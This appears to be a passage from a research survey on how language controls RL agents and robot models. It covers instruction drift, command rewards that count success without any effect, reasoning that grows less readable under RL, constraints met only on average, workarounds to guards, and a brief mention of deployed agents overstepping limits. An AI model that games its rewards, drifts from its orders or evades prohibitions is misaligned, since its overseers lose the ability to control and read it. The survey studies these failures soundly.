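The most direct remedy is to *freeze the executor* and use RL to train only the instructor. For example, *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses RL to train one language model to write reasoning that helps another, frozen model. InstructRL's fixed prior protected the instruction's meaning in a similar way. Freezing the executor prevents it from changing how it interprets an order, but also from learning to carry out orders better than the people it imitated.

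Xu and colleagues estimated the size of that drawback. One of their agents, Switch, used an imitation-trained policy whenever it received an order and an RL-trained policy otherwise. They compared it with an agent trained only with RL after its initial imitation training, and with one trained using RED, their method of alternating RL with further imitation. One scripted commander ordered the units best suited to beating the enemy, and another ordered the least suited.

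| Orders | Switch | RL only | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best units | 78.7% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| None | 57.5% | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| Worst units | 0.2% | 15.9% | 0.9% |

These are win rates. With good orders, Switch's win rate was 14 percentage points lower than RED's, which is roughly how much is lost when the executor stops improving. In the last row, as with random orders, a low win rate suggests that the agent obeyed. The RL-only agent won about one game in six, so it was probably ignoring some of its orders.

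Continued training on human data, as in RED, gave the highest win rate under good orders while keeping the agent obedient to bad ones. It requires many recordings of people following orders, which developers have to keep using throughout training. They also have to balance imitation against RL, because too much imitation would reproduce people's tactical mistakes and too little would let the meanings of the orders change.

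People barely noticed the improvement. Thirty student volunteers ranked four agents by how well they followed orders, with 1 as the best. RED averaged 2.3, Switch 2.4 and the agent with only RL 2.8. Xu and colleagues suspect that the students favoured whichever agent they had tried first. The agent with only RL also still followed simple orders fairly well. When told to build a particular unit at the start of a game, it did so in 82–99% of tests, depending on the unit. This measure is more lenient than the off-diagonal mass, since an agent could pass by building the right unit along with others.

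*Multitask training* needs no further human data, but it needs several tasks that use the same words and reward different choices. If spearmen were the strongest unit in every version of MiniRTS, the meaning of "swordman" would presumably drift in all of them. Changing the rules is easy in a game but much harder in a warehouse. The extra tasks can also reduce performance on the task that matters. In one version of MiniRTS, the multitask agent won 83.5% of games after longer training, compared with 91.4% for an agent trained on that version alone.

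Of the three remedies, continued imitation has the best evidence in MiniRTS, because Xu and colleagues tested it with orders that would lose the game. But nobody has reported its off-diagonal mass, so it can't be compared directly with multitask training.

### Commands that succeed without doing anything

Developers can also reward the executor for following each command. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, did this in MicroRTS, a similar strategy game. Their 16 commands are fixed codes such as HEAVY, for building heavy units, and have no free wording. A program checks whether the executor fulfilled each command. Training aims for a success rate of 80% and changes the weight λ of a command's reward according to

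λ ← λ + η(0.8 − success rate),

where η sets the size of the change. The weight rises when the executor falls short. By the end of training, every command had a success rate of at least 75%.

The researchers then ran an instruction-swap test. They paused training, replayed games with the same random seed and changed one command partway through.

| Command | Success rate in training | What they measured | Without the command | With it |
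|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAVY | 75% | Heavy units' share of new army | 0 | 1 |
| RANGED | 80% | Ranged units' share of new army | 0 | 1 |
| GROW | 82% | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| OFFENSE | 79% | Army's position (0 = own base, 1 = enemy's) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| HARASS | 79% | Workers' share in the enemy's half | 0.109 | 0.088 |

The first three commands clearly worked. HEAVY worked even when it was a bad choice. Against one opponent, the agent won all eight games with an order for light units and lost all eight when HEAVY replaced that order. OFFENSE and HARASS had no measurable effect, although their success rates in training were as high as the others'.

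The success rates were misleading partly because of when the commands were given. OFFENSE became available only once the executor had an army, and by then the army often advanced under any command. The checker for HARASS also often accepted what the executor would have done anyway. As a result, nothing pushed the weights up. Leenders and colleagues propose calculating the success rate from paired games, which would reward the executor only for differences that the command makes.

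The executor learned everything from scratch and these two commands never acquired an effect, so they had not drifted. But a drifted command could go unnoticed in the same way, and a swap test would reveal either problem. The study has only one training run per method. The method also requires somebody to write a checker for every command, which is much easier for "build heavy units" than for "defend sensibly".

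### Drift in plans and written reasoning

A similar problem can arise when language models are rewarded for writing plans that work. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a model to translate instructions into a formal language that a program called a solver can use to compute a plan. The model could earn reward for a specification that is solvable but describes a different task. Their method succeeds on 70.8% of problems, and is both successful and faithful to the instruction on 66.3%. They report semantic drift of 6.4%, which matches the share of successes that were unfaithful, (70.8 − 66.3) ÷ 70.8. The remaining drift is small, but it can't be detected from the success rate alone.

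Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study the reasoning that models write before answering. They trained three small language models on school mathematics, either by having them imitate worked solutions or by RL that rewarded only the final answer. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed which answer the trained model would give. For two of the three models, the guesses were less accurate after RL than after imitation. There was almost no difference for the third, which could already solve many of the problems and improved largely by learning to stop after answering.

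For the two models that drifted, each training run's reasoning was also harder for the other runs to follow than the imitation-trained models' reasoning was. Each run seems to have drifted differently, so someone who had learned to read one model's reasoning could not rely on that experience with the next.

Written reasoning is not an order to an executor, and its wording can become strange. The MiniRTS instructor's orders always looked normal because it could only choose among 500 sentences that people had written. A person supervising a drifted instructor-executor pair would have read "build a swordman" and had no reason to suspect that the executor would build a spearman.

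Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning to get more capable models. The proof doesn't show that readability has to suffer, because their definition of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Under that definition, a model that wrote perfectly clear English and always gave the right answer would have drifted infinitely far from people, because people sometimes get the answer wrong.

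## Can people control an agent with prohibitions and descriptions?

The order "build a spearman" names the action the player wants. People also influence each other by describing what is true or valuable ("the enemy has cavalry") and by prohibiting things ("don't leave the base undefended"). Both leave more for the agent to decide, because a description doesn't name an action and a prohibition only rules some out.

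### Naming a choice or explaining what is valuable

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions with descriptions in a *contextual bandit*. In this setting, the agent repeatedly sees a few options, picks one and receives a reward that depends only on that option. Its choice doesn't affect which options come next, so it never has to plan ahead.

In their example, the options are mushrooms, and a guide advises a tourist who is picking them. Each mushroom a has features such as green or spotted. φ(a) lists these features as ones and zeros, and w lists what each feature is worth. The reward is

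R(a, w) = w · φ(a),

which adds up the values of the mushroom's features. The guide knows w, but the tourist does not. The guide makes one remark u about the current patch s, and the tourist then chooses according to a policy π(a | u, s). In this patch, the remark is worth

U_present = Σₐ π(a | u, s) R(a, w).

U_future is the average of the same quantity over all the patches the tourist might visit later. If the tourist visits H patches, including this one, the remark is worth an average of

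U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

per patch. Sumers and colleagues call H the *horizon* and use it to measure autonomy. At H = 1 the guide is present for the tourist's only choice, while at a large H the tourist makes most choices alone.

An instruction names one mushroom. The tourist takes it if it is there and otherwise picks one at random. A description gives the value of one feature, and the tourist takes the mushroom that looks best based on that value.

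Suppose, with invented numbers, that green is worth 2, spots are worth 1 and nothing else matters. Today's patch has a spotted green mushroom (worth 3), a plain green one (2) and a spotted red one (1). Every later patch has three mushrooms the tourist has never seen: a striped green one (2), a spotted blue one (1) and a plain blue one (0).

If told "Take the spotted green one," the tourist earns 3 today. That mushroom doesn't grow in the later patches, so the tourist picks at random there and earns 1 on average. If told "Green is worth 2," the tourist doesn't know which of today's two green mushrooms is better and earns 2.5 on average. But in every later patch, the tourist picks the striped green mushroom and earns 2.

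| Patches visited | Total after the instruction | Total after the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8.5 |

The description is better from the second patch on, but the instruction would stay ahead if the spotted green mushroom grew in every patch. Having more mushrooms in a patch also favors the instruction, because a single feature is then less likely to identify the best mushroom.

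Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated guides for nine mushrooms and all 84 possible patches of three. With one patch to visit, instructions produced the highest possible average reward, 1.75. With more patches to visit, descriptions did better. In one case, the simulated guide described the value of green although no mushroom in the current patch was green.

A person who describes the reward instead of giving an instruction leaves the choice of action to the agent. The model assumes that the agent is trying to maximize that reward. An agent trained for a different reward could learn from a person that a vase is valuable and still knock it over.

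### What people told the tourists

Sumers and colleagues also asked people to play the guide. After screening, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists by choosing remarks from menus. Each tourist was going to visit the patch on the screen and zero, one or three unknown patches. Participants preferred to give instructions to tourists visiting only the patch on the screen and descriptions to the others, and more than 90 of them used both. So people seem to adjust their advice to an agent's autonomy without being trained to.

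The tourists were fictional, so the researchers gave the 2,772 remarks to simulated listeners and calculated how well each would do in future patches. A listener that took the remarks literally earned 0.79 per patch. A *pragmatic* listener, which inferred the values and horizon that would have led a guide to make the remark, earned 0.94.

The pragmatic listener's whole gain came from instructions, with which it earned 0.42 more than the literal listener. It could infer from "take the spotted green one" that green or spots were probably valuable. With descriptions, it earned 0.07 less than the literal listener. Its model of the guide allowed for exaggeration, so when the guide said that spots were worth 1, it also considered 2 quite likely, but the participants nearly always told the truth. An agent that reasons about why a person said something can therefore depart from what the person said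 even when it was true.

The advice also helped agents that then learned by trial and error. Over 25 choices, an agent without advice scored 12.1 points less than it would have by always choosing the best mushroom. The gap was 10.2 points for an agent that took the advice literally and 9.4 for the best pragmatic listener.

These listeners already knew what every word referred to, heard only one remark, and made choices that had no later consequences. Most agents in the earlier experiments had to learn what the words meant and take many steps to reach a goal.

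### Correcting the agent's picture of the world

Sumers and colleagues' descriptions were about value, but a description can also explain how the world works. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Guided World Models*, use such descriptions to change a *world model*, the part of an agent that predicts what will happen after each action. Their model has the form

M(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁ | hₜ, ℓ).

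The model predicts the next state, the next reward and whether the episode ends, based on the history so far and a written manual.

They argue that this would give people more efficient control because an agent can use one world model for many tasks. Suppose a robot has learned ten household tasks and the floor becomes slippery. Without a world model, someone would have to collect new data for each task. With one, a person could say once that the floor is slippery, and the robot could practise all ten tasks again inside the corrected model, without new experience in the real house. The practice would take time, so this would not work for redirecting a robot in the middle of a task.

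Zhang and colleagues tested their model in *Messenger*, a game on a ten-by-ten grid. The player has to fetch a message (worth 0.5 points) and take it to a goal (worth 1) while avoiding an enemy. The player loses a point and the game ends if they touch the enemy or reach the goal without the message. Any of 12 characters, such as a mage or an airplane, can be the message, the goal or the enemy, and each one chases the player, flees or stays still. The manual describes the three characters in the current game. In one line, a fleeing plane "has the classified report".

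The model learned from about 100,000 recorded games and their manuals. There were three tests with unfamiliar games:

- *NewCombo* puts together three characters that never appeared in the same training game, but each keeps its old role and movement.
- *NewAttr* uses three characters that did appear together, but gives each of them a new role, a new movement or both.
- *NewAll* combines both changes. A mage that always chased the player in training might now flee, in unfamiliar company.

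A model that has only memorised how mages behave will fail the last two tests. The researchers' model finds the line of the manual that mentions each character, then picks out the words about that character's role and movement. They compared it with a model that received no text, a standard transformer (the usual architecture for language models), a version in which ChatGPT matched lines to characters, and a version given a perfect reading of the manual.

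They then placed untrained agents in 90 games. Before playing the real game, each agent practised only inside its world model, where an expert suggested good moves.

| World model | Correct reward predictions, NewAll | Score, NewCombo | Score, NewAttr | Score, NewAll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 15% | 0.75 | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| Standard transformer | 50% | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT matching | 25% | 0.82 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
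| Zhang and colleagues' design | 70% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Perfect reading | 77% | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The first column covers the cases where the model predicted a gain or loss of points. The maximum score is 1.5, and the margin of error is about 0.2.

The text made a large difference when characters behaved in new ways. In the hardest test, it raised the average reward by 0.83 points. The paper describes this as a three- to fourfold increase, but a ratio is meaningless when one of the scores is negative. The gain from text depended on good advice during practice. With a weaker expert and a different way of learning from it, the agent scored 0.13 in the hardest test, compared with −0.33 without text.

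The architecture also affected how well the agent used the manual. In some training runs, the standard transformer used the manual as effectively as the researchers' design did, but in others it did about as badly as the model without text. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent given a manual will learn to use it.

This is good evidence that text can determine what a world model predicts, but weaker evidence that people can correct agents, because the manuals stood in for human feedback and were always true. Each game also had only one task, so the experiment didn't test whether one correction changes many behaviours. A better test would be to start with a manual that has one wrong line, correct that line and check whether the agent's behaviour changes on several tasks. Zhang and colleagues say that their model still performs poorly and that grid worlds "severely underrepresent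 the real world".

### How a prohibition becomes a cost

The third kind of sentence limits what the agent may do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced *HazardWorld*, a set of tasks in which an agent collects rewards while obeying a written limit. In the grid version, the agent looks for a ball, a box and a key among tiles of lava, water and grass. A second version simulates a robot moving among obstacles.

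Mechanical Turk workers wrote 984 limits for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. *Budgetary* limits restrict how often the agent may do something, such as walking on lava "only up to 5 times". *Relational* limits set a distance, such as staying more than two steps away from water. *Sequential* limits depend on what happened earlier, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

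The agent turns each text x into two things. The first is a cost, C(s, a, x), which is 1 when an action breaks the limit or uses up part of a budget, and 0 otherwise. The second is a threshold, h(x), for the total cost allowed. Training then looks for the policy that

maximises E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ C(sₜ, aₜ, x)] ≤ h(x).

For the lava example, every step onto lava costs 1 and the threshold is 5.

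One network, the interpreter, reads the text and the agent's seven-by-seven view. It marks the forbidden tiles in a grid of the same size, called a mask, and predicts the threshold. For sequential limits, it also tracks where the agent has been, so that water becomes forbidden only after the agent has touched grass. A second network, the policy, receives the view, the mask and a running count of how far the agent is over its budget.

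Yang and colleagues first trained the interpreter, using a randomly moving agent and the correct masks and thresholds. They then trained the policy using costs from the interpreter. This separation lets a person impose two limits at once by adding their masks together, without retraining the policy.

### Unfamiliar wording and familiar limits

The tests used new maps and a new reward. The key was now worth -3 points instead of 3. The agent could practise the new task, but it no longer received a signal from the game when it broke a limit.

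At best, the agent with an explicit mask earned 11 times as much reward as competing methods and reduced violations of its limits by a factor of 1.8. The reward figure overstates the improvement because the main competitor, which fed the text straight into the policy, often earned almost no reward. The comparison still suggests that an explicit mask helps an agent use a written limit.

The test sentences were new to the agent, but they expressed the same set of limits as in training, such as a ban on lava worded differently. The test therefore shows that people can phrase a familiar prohibition in their own words, but it does not show that they can control the agent with a new kind of prohibition.

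Later work relies less on hand-written costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) trains the agent on language models' predictions of when an action breaks a limit, instead of on the true costs. The agents became safer but were sometimes too cautious, because the predictor could mistake a risky but permitted action for a violation.

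Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, point out that most earlier methods needed an expert to design a cost function for each limit. Their method estimates whether a whole episode breaks a written limit, then spreads the cost over the steps that led to the violation. In the paper's examples, the cost rises as the agent gets closer to breaking the limit, which could give the agent an earlier warning. But the method also assigns small costs to some safe steps.

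### When the robot picks the forbidden object

HazardWorld keeps the limit separate from the task, but people often put both in one sentence. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave robots instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". The robots ran VLA models that had learned by imitation from positive instructions only.

In simulation, one of these models succeeded on 92.8% of positive instructions and 2.6% of those with an exclusion. On a real robot arm, the figures were 91.6% and 12.4%, and in a cooking task the arm failed in all 50 trials with an exclusion. A robot that picked objects at random would probably have done better. The model probably failed because naming an object draws the robot towards it, even when the name follows the word "except".

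Li and colleagues then added a small set of layers to the model and trained them so that an instruction with an exclusion has nearly the same effect inside the model as a positive instruction that satisfies it. For example, "any food except the chips" should work like "the hamburger". The training required no new demonstrations. Success with exclusions rose to 88.5% in simulation and 88.8% on the real arm, while success with positive instructions barely changed. When a separate model instead rewrote each exclusion as a positive command, success in simulation was 55.7%.

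The robots already had the necessary motor skills, so the problem was how the words affected their choices. But the researchers adapted the model to a given set of exclusions, so the result doesn't show that it would obey an exclusion it wasn't trained on. The robots also had no reward for choosing the forbidden object, which makes their situation easier than an RL agent's.

### Limits that a reward can outbid

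The simplest way to teach an RL agent a limit is to subtract points for breaking it. Suppose the key in HazardWorld is worth 3 points and lies behind two tiles of lava. If the penalty is 1 point per lava tile, the agent gains 1 point by crossing. If the penalty is 2, the agent would lose 1 point, so it stays away, but it would still cross for a reward of 5. A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. However, Yang and colleagues note that a very large penalty can make training unstable and produce an agent that does not move.

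Constrained training avoids a fixed price. A common approach is to maximise

J_R − λ(J_C − h),

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost and h the threshold. Training raises λ whenever the expected cost is above the threshold, much as Leenders and colleagues raised the weight of a command that their agent was neglecting. Yang and colleagues used a related method that alternates between improving the reward and moving the policy back within the limit.

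If this works, the agent can't exceed the limit on average cost to earn more reward. The reward can still affect how violations are distributed across episodes. Under a limit of five steps on lava, an agent that takes none in half of its episodes and ten in the other half meets the limit with an average of exactly five, but it breaks the person's rule half the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they limit violations only on average and leave a limit of zero violations to future work. More recent methods also limit only the average, and *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes the standard ones as maximising reward under a limit on expected cost.

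A learned limit is also only a tendency of the policy. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes robots whose safety comes entirely from training for this, since nothing checks their actions against the limit while they operate. It proposes a separate safety layer to check them.

### Taking the action away

A limit outside the policy removes forbidden actions before the agent can carry them out. If A(hₜ) is the set of actions available after the history hₜ, and a program G returns 1 for permitted actions and 0 for forbidden ones, the agent can only use

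{a ∈ A(hₜ) : G(hₜ, a) = 1}.

However large the reward for stepping onto lava, an agent under such a guard cannot take that step, provided that the guard recognises it.

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly by giving agents the same rules either as text or as a guard. The agents were prompted LLMs with no RL training. They were tested on ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In ScienceWorld, examining a substance before selecting the thermometer can end an episode immediately. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent broke a rule.

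| How the agent received the rules | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 70% | 40% |
| As text | 70% | 39% |
| As a guard | 0% | 1% |

The text was correct but had almost no effect. The agents ran on fairly small or inexpensive language models, and a stronger model might follow the text more often. The near-zero rates in the last row are partly guaranteed, because the researchers counted violations with the same guard that blocked them. In a separate comparison of versions of the method on ScienceWorld, the full version had a violation rate of 16.7%.

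The guards also raised the agents' scores, by 10.1 points on ScienceWorld and 8.0 on WebShop, because the rules prevented mistakes. But a person's prohibition will often make the task harder. The guard would still block the forbidden action, since it doesn't depend on what the agent gains, but the agent might look for a permitted action with the same result. An online shop offers few such workarounds, unlike the computer systems where deployed software agents have sometimes overstepped their limits.

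A guard can also be wrong. In MetaAct, an LLM studies failed and successful episodes and fills in one of six rule templates, which a fixed program turns into a guard. Failures that fit none of the templates can still happen. A badly chosen rule can also block useful actions, so the researchers first test each guard on old recordings. On new recordings, the harmful blocking rate was 6.5% for guards that passed this test and 23.1% for those that failed.

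Language is still useful when a guard enforces the rules. With one language model, blocking forbidden actions and telling the agent which rule it had broken raised the ScienceWorld score by 8.6 points. The message alone raised it by 5.7 points and did not stop all violations. When the guard blocked an action, the message helped the agent find something else to do.

Someone still has to decide which rules apply and translate them. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a method that selects, from a collection of written safety rules, those that seem relevant to a robot's current task, but it warns that the selection may leave out a critical rule or miss a new hazard. In MetaAct, the LLM rather than a person wrote the rules, deriving them from past failures. To enforce "don't touch the tree beside the house", a guard would need a reliable way to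 recognise that tree and every action that touches it.

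## Does the agent respond to the words or to the scene?

Orders, descriptions and prohibitions give a person control only if the words affect what the agent does. As the example with the red and blue balls showed, an agent can score well while ignoring the words if the scene reveals the task. Several research groups have tested for this by removing, shuffling or swapping instructions, mostly in vision-language-action (VLA) models that control robot arms or cars. Most of these models learned by imitation, but an RL agent could also learn to rely on the scene instead of the words.

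### When the picture predicts the task

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot learns from 300 recordings in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Recordings of "pick up the soup" | Recordings of "pick up the butter" | Best score without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50% |

During training, the agent needs to link "soup" and "butter" to different objects only in kitchen C. A policy that ignores the words is right in 250 of the 300 recordings, but it gives soup to someone who asks for butter in kitchen A.

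*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) also derives a limit on how much the words can improve a prediction. That limit is zero bits in kitchens A and B and one bit in C, an average of a third of a bit.

*LangGap* (2026) offers another explanation for why models ignore words, citing an audit of VLA training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. But repetition alone doesn't make words redundant. Kitchen C has only two sentences, and a robot still needs them to choose correctly.

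### Removing and swapping a robot arm's instructions

Many VLA developers report their results on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, divided into four suites of ten. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's tests repeat the training tasks, with barely visible changes to where the objects start. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, as in kitchen C, but in the other suites the scene often reveals the task.

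*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven kinds of change. The researchers doubted that this reflected a good understanding of language, so they tried blank instructions. On the Object suite, the widely used model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one.

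They then kept the scenes of the Object suite and named a different target, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the runs they examined, the robot fetched the object it had learned to fetch in that scene.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The table compares the results with OpenVLA-OFT's scores on Fei and colleagues' reworded instructions.

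| LIBERO suite | "Do something" (π0, with added steering) | Reworded instructions (OpenVLA-OFT) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Spatial | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| Long | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| Goal | 5.4% | 53.2% |

A robot that does the obvious thing when told to "do something" hasn't made a mistake, so the first column is a measure of how much the scenes give away. In the Goal suite they give away nothing, and that is also where rewording did the most damage. (Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions caused a large drop only on the Long suite. This is hard to reconcile with the Goal suite, where no model could tell from the picture which of ten tasks a person wanted.)

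Fei and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they conclude that almost all the models ignore their instructions. An agent that ignored the words would succeed on about one Goal task in ten, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on more than half even with reworded instructions. It seems to have learned to use the words where the training scenes required it. The swap test used the suite where the problem was most pronounced, so its near-zero result is closer to a worst case than to an average.

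Further training by RL did not solve the problem. RIPT-VLA starts from OpenVLA-OFT and trains it for task success, but it scored lower than OpenVLA-OFT on reworded instructions, with 77.6% against 79.5% overall and 45.4% against 53.2% on the Goal suite. This is unsurprising, because rewarding success gives the agent as little incentive to use the words as imitation does.

### Following words without looking

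Zhou and colleagues ran similar tests on OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, three well-known VLA models. In one suite, the models succeeded in 90–98% of attempts when the researchers paraphrased the instruction and in 0–1% when they changed the task. The new tasks also came with new sets of objects, though, and the models might have failed for that reason. In clearer examples, a model that received "xxx" as its instruction still put the salad dressing in the basket, and a model whose target object was missing made nearly the same movements as when it was present.

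Another test moved the objects. In the Goal suite, where a robot has to use the words, OpenVLA succeeded in about 98% of attempts with the usual layout and in none with the new one. π0's success rate also fell to zero, while π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts.

These robots probably used the instruction to choose among memorised movements. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) calls this instruction-conditioned retrieval and distinguishes it from ignoring the words. It describes an experiment on π0.5 in which researchers replaced the instruction-dependent part of the model's internal input with the corresponding part from another task, and the arm went to that task's object.

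A robot like this can pass an instruction-swap test in a familiar scene. If it has learned that "butter" means "reach to the left", it will fetch the butter as long as the butter stays on the left. A tester therefore has to move the objects as well as change the words. A robot that has only memorised positions would be of little use to a person in a real kitchen, where things rarely stay in one place.

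### The same tests on driving models

*Cartender* applies three tests to driving models that other groups had released. Removal deletes the instruction and measures how far the predicted path moves. Shuffling gives each recorded scene an instruction from another scene and measures how much worse the model predicts the recorded drive. If the prediction gets no worse, it doesn't depend on which instruction the model receives. Swapping is the paired test described earlier, in which the model has to follow each of two reasonable instructions for the same scene.

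| Model | Average distance from the recorded path | Shift after removal | Increase in loss after shuffling | Fulfilled both instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive | 1.413 m | 0.064 m | not available | 21.13% |
| SimLingo | 0.842 m | 2.511 m | 0.232 (route), 1.289 (speed) | 50.00% |
| LMDrive | 0.203 m | 0.178 m | 0.011 | 3.20% |

Each model used its own data and instruction format, so the rows are not a ranking. Qwen-Drive had no suitable instruction input, so the researchers added one. Still, LMDrive's row shows that a model can predict recorded drives to within about 20 centimetres yet almost never fulfil both instructions in a pair. A model can also react strongly to instructions without following them correctly. SimLingo clearly used its instructions but failed to fulfil at least one of them in half the pairs.

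A model with no language input fulfilled 20.37% of individual requests without changing its path, because some people asked for what it was going to do anyway. Counting pairs of requests removes this credit.

### Training on the alternatives

The most direct remedy is to make the training data more like kitchen C, so that training penalises a policy that ignores the words. SimLingo was trained on data of this kind, made in simulation by pairing recorded situations with alternative drives and instructions. This may explain why it responded to the words more than the other two models did.

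Separating the influence of the words from that of the scene is harder with real recordings, because each one shows only what the robot actually did. *CAST* adds *counterfactual labels*, which describe other things the robot could have done in a recorded scene, and compares two models that differ only in whether they were trained with these labels. In navigation, the model without them largely ignored language, but it could still follow "move between the rows of chairs" by avoiding collisions. In a manipulation task with distracting objects, the same model often wavered between putting something in the pot and putting it on the cloth. The model with counterfactual labels succeeded twice as often.

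*Cartender* used a vision-language model to propose alternative drives, each with an instruction, for 2,487 recorded scenes. A program turned the proposals into paths and rejected those that broke rules on physics or comfort, leaving 8,974 of 14,412. An automated judge of driving quality gave these an average score of 8.20, compared with 7.91 for the original drives. No car drove the alternatives, so these checks don't guarantee that each would have avoided a collision.

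The next table shows how often the trained models carried out both instructions in a pair. The two instructions were either for different manoeuvres or for the same manoeuvre done differently, such as braking gently or hard.

| Training | Different manoeuvres | Different manner |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives only | 23.67% | 3.13% |
| With alternative drives | 39.50% | 9.03% |
| With alternatives and a gate on the language input | 45.83% | 12.85% |
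| With alternatives, a gate and a reward (*Cartender*) | 57.00% | 35.07% |

The alternative drives account for almost half of the gain on manoeuvres.

Xie and colleagues use a related idea in RL. Besides learning from rewards, their agent learns to match each recorded episode with the instruction given in it and reject a randomly chosen one. On unfamiliar BabyAI tasks, it succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a standard method that also learns from recordings. On the hardest type of instruction, putting one object next to another, the figures were 49.1% and 27.6%. The agent also estimates the full range of possible rewards instead of only their average, so these scores don't show how much the matching contributed.

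### Rewards that compare alternatives

Imitation trains a model to stay close to an example path, but a path can be close without following the instruction. For example, gentle and hard braking may start with nearly the same path. *Cartender* therefore generates 24 candidate paths and uses RL to train the part of the model that ranks them. The reward measures how well a path matches the instruction, with more weight on moments when the car's motion changes.

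The researchers replaced this stage with the same amount of imitation to isolate the effect of the reward. Success fell to 50.00% for manoeuvres and 4.51% for manner. The reward seems to have helped most with details that imitation missed.

But the improvement in manner is fragile. When the researchers optimised the same reward with a different algorithm, success was 58.17% on manoeuvres but only 4.86% on manner. The test of manner also had just 96 pairs. The model braked earlier when asked to brake early than when asked to brake late only 35% of the time.

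### Turning the language up or down

Developers can also change how strongly the words influence an agent's actions, as SIMA 1's developers did with classifier-free guidance. Fang and colleagues use a similar method for robot arms, combining a VLA model with a policy that has no language input. They report consistent improvements on swapped instructions, in simulation and on real robots, without retraining the VLA model. Neither method can help a model whose predictions don't depend on the words at all.

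Other methods act during training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traces the shortcut to visual features that influence the choice of action in the model's early layers. Its remedy, *task scrubbing*, makes language more influential while the model learns to predict actions, without removing anything from the picture. Lian and colleagues add a reward for actions that reveal something about the instruction that the scene doesn't. This reward can work only if the training data includes some scenes like kitchen C.

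### Requests the scene rules out

An agent shouldn't follow every instruction. If a passenger says "turn left" where there is no room to turn, the car should stay on course. *Cartender* handles such cases with a gate that estimates how well the scene supports the requested manoeuvre and weights the words accordingly, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (their ordinary effect).

With the gate on, the car carried out 14.18% of the requests that the scene made unsuitable, down from 53.36% with the gate off. A car that ignored its passengers could also achieve a low figure, so how often the car follows suitable requests matters too. That rate also fell, from 61.6% to 43.8%.

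The car's score is the average of the share of suitable requests it followed and the share of unsuitable ones it didn't carry out. It scored 54.1% without the gate and 64.8% with it. A gate with the same setting in every scene reached 61.9%, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from making the car less responsive to language in general, and the rest came from recognising which requests were unsuitable.

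This is a form of restraint, but the gate only weakens the influence of the words and doesn't produce an explicit refusal. A passenger whose request has no effect can't tell whether the gate suppressed it for safety or the car failed to respond to it.

### Template commands and people's own words

An agent that uses its instructions may still fail when somebody phrases them in an unexpected way. Instruction-following RL agents used to learn mostly from sentences that a simulator generated from templates, and these sentences are less varied and ambiguous than people's requests.

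Researchers addressed this in 2020 by passing the template commands through BERT, a pretrained language model. They trained an RL agent to find everyday objects in a simulated 3D room and position them relative to one another. The agent trained only on templates, but it did well above chance on instructions that people had written. BERT added knowledge of ordinary language that the templates lacked. It tends to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, so behaviour learned for a template could carry over to a person's version of it.

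Current VLA models build on much larger language models and are tested on harder wording. In one of Fei and colleagues' rewritten instructions, a plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food". An LLM wrote these instructions, so they test unusual phrasing but not necessarily the phrasing people would use. Fei and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied examples, some with rewritten instructions. Its score on new rewrites rose from 81.0% to 85.8% overall, and from 47.6% to 55.1% on the Goal suite.

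Two results from October 2026 are similar or better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.86% on the reworded instructions for a model with no extra training on such variations, but notes that this doesn't show that the model understands all language variations. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% for a model that also predicts how the scene will change.

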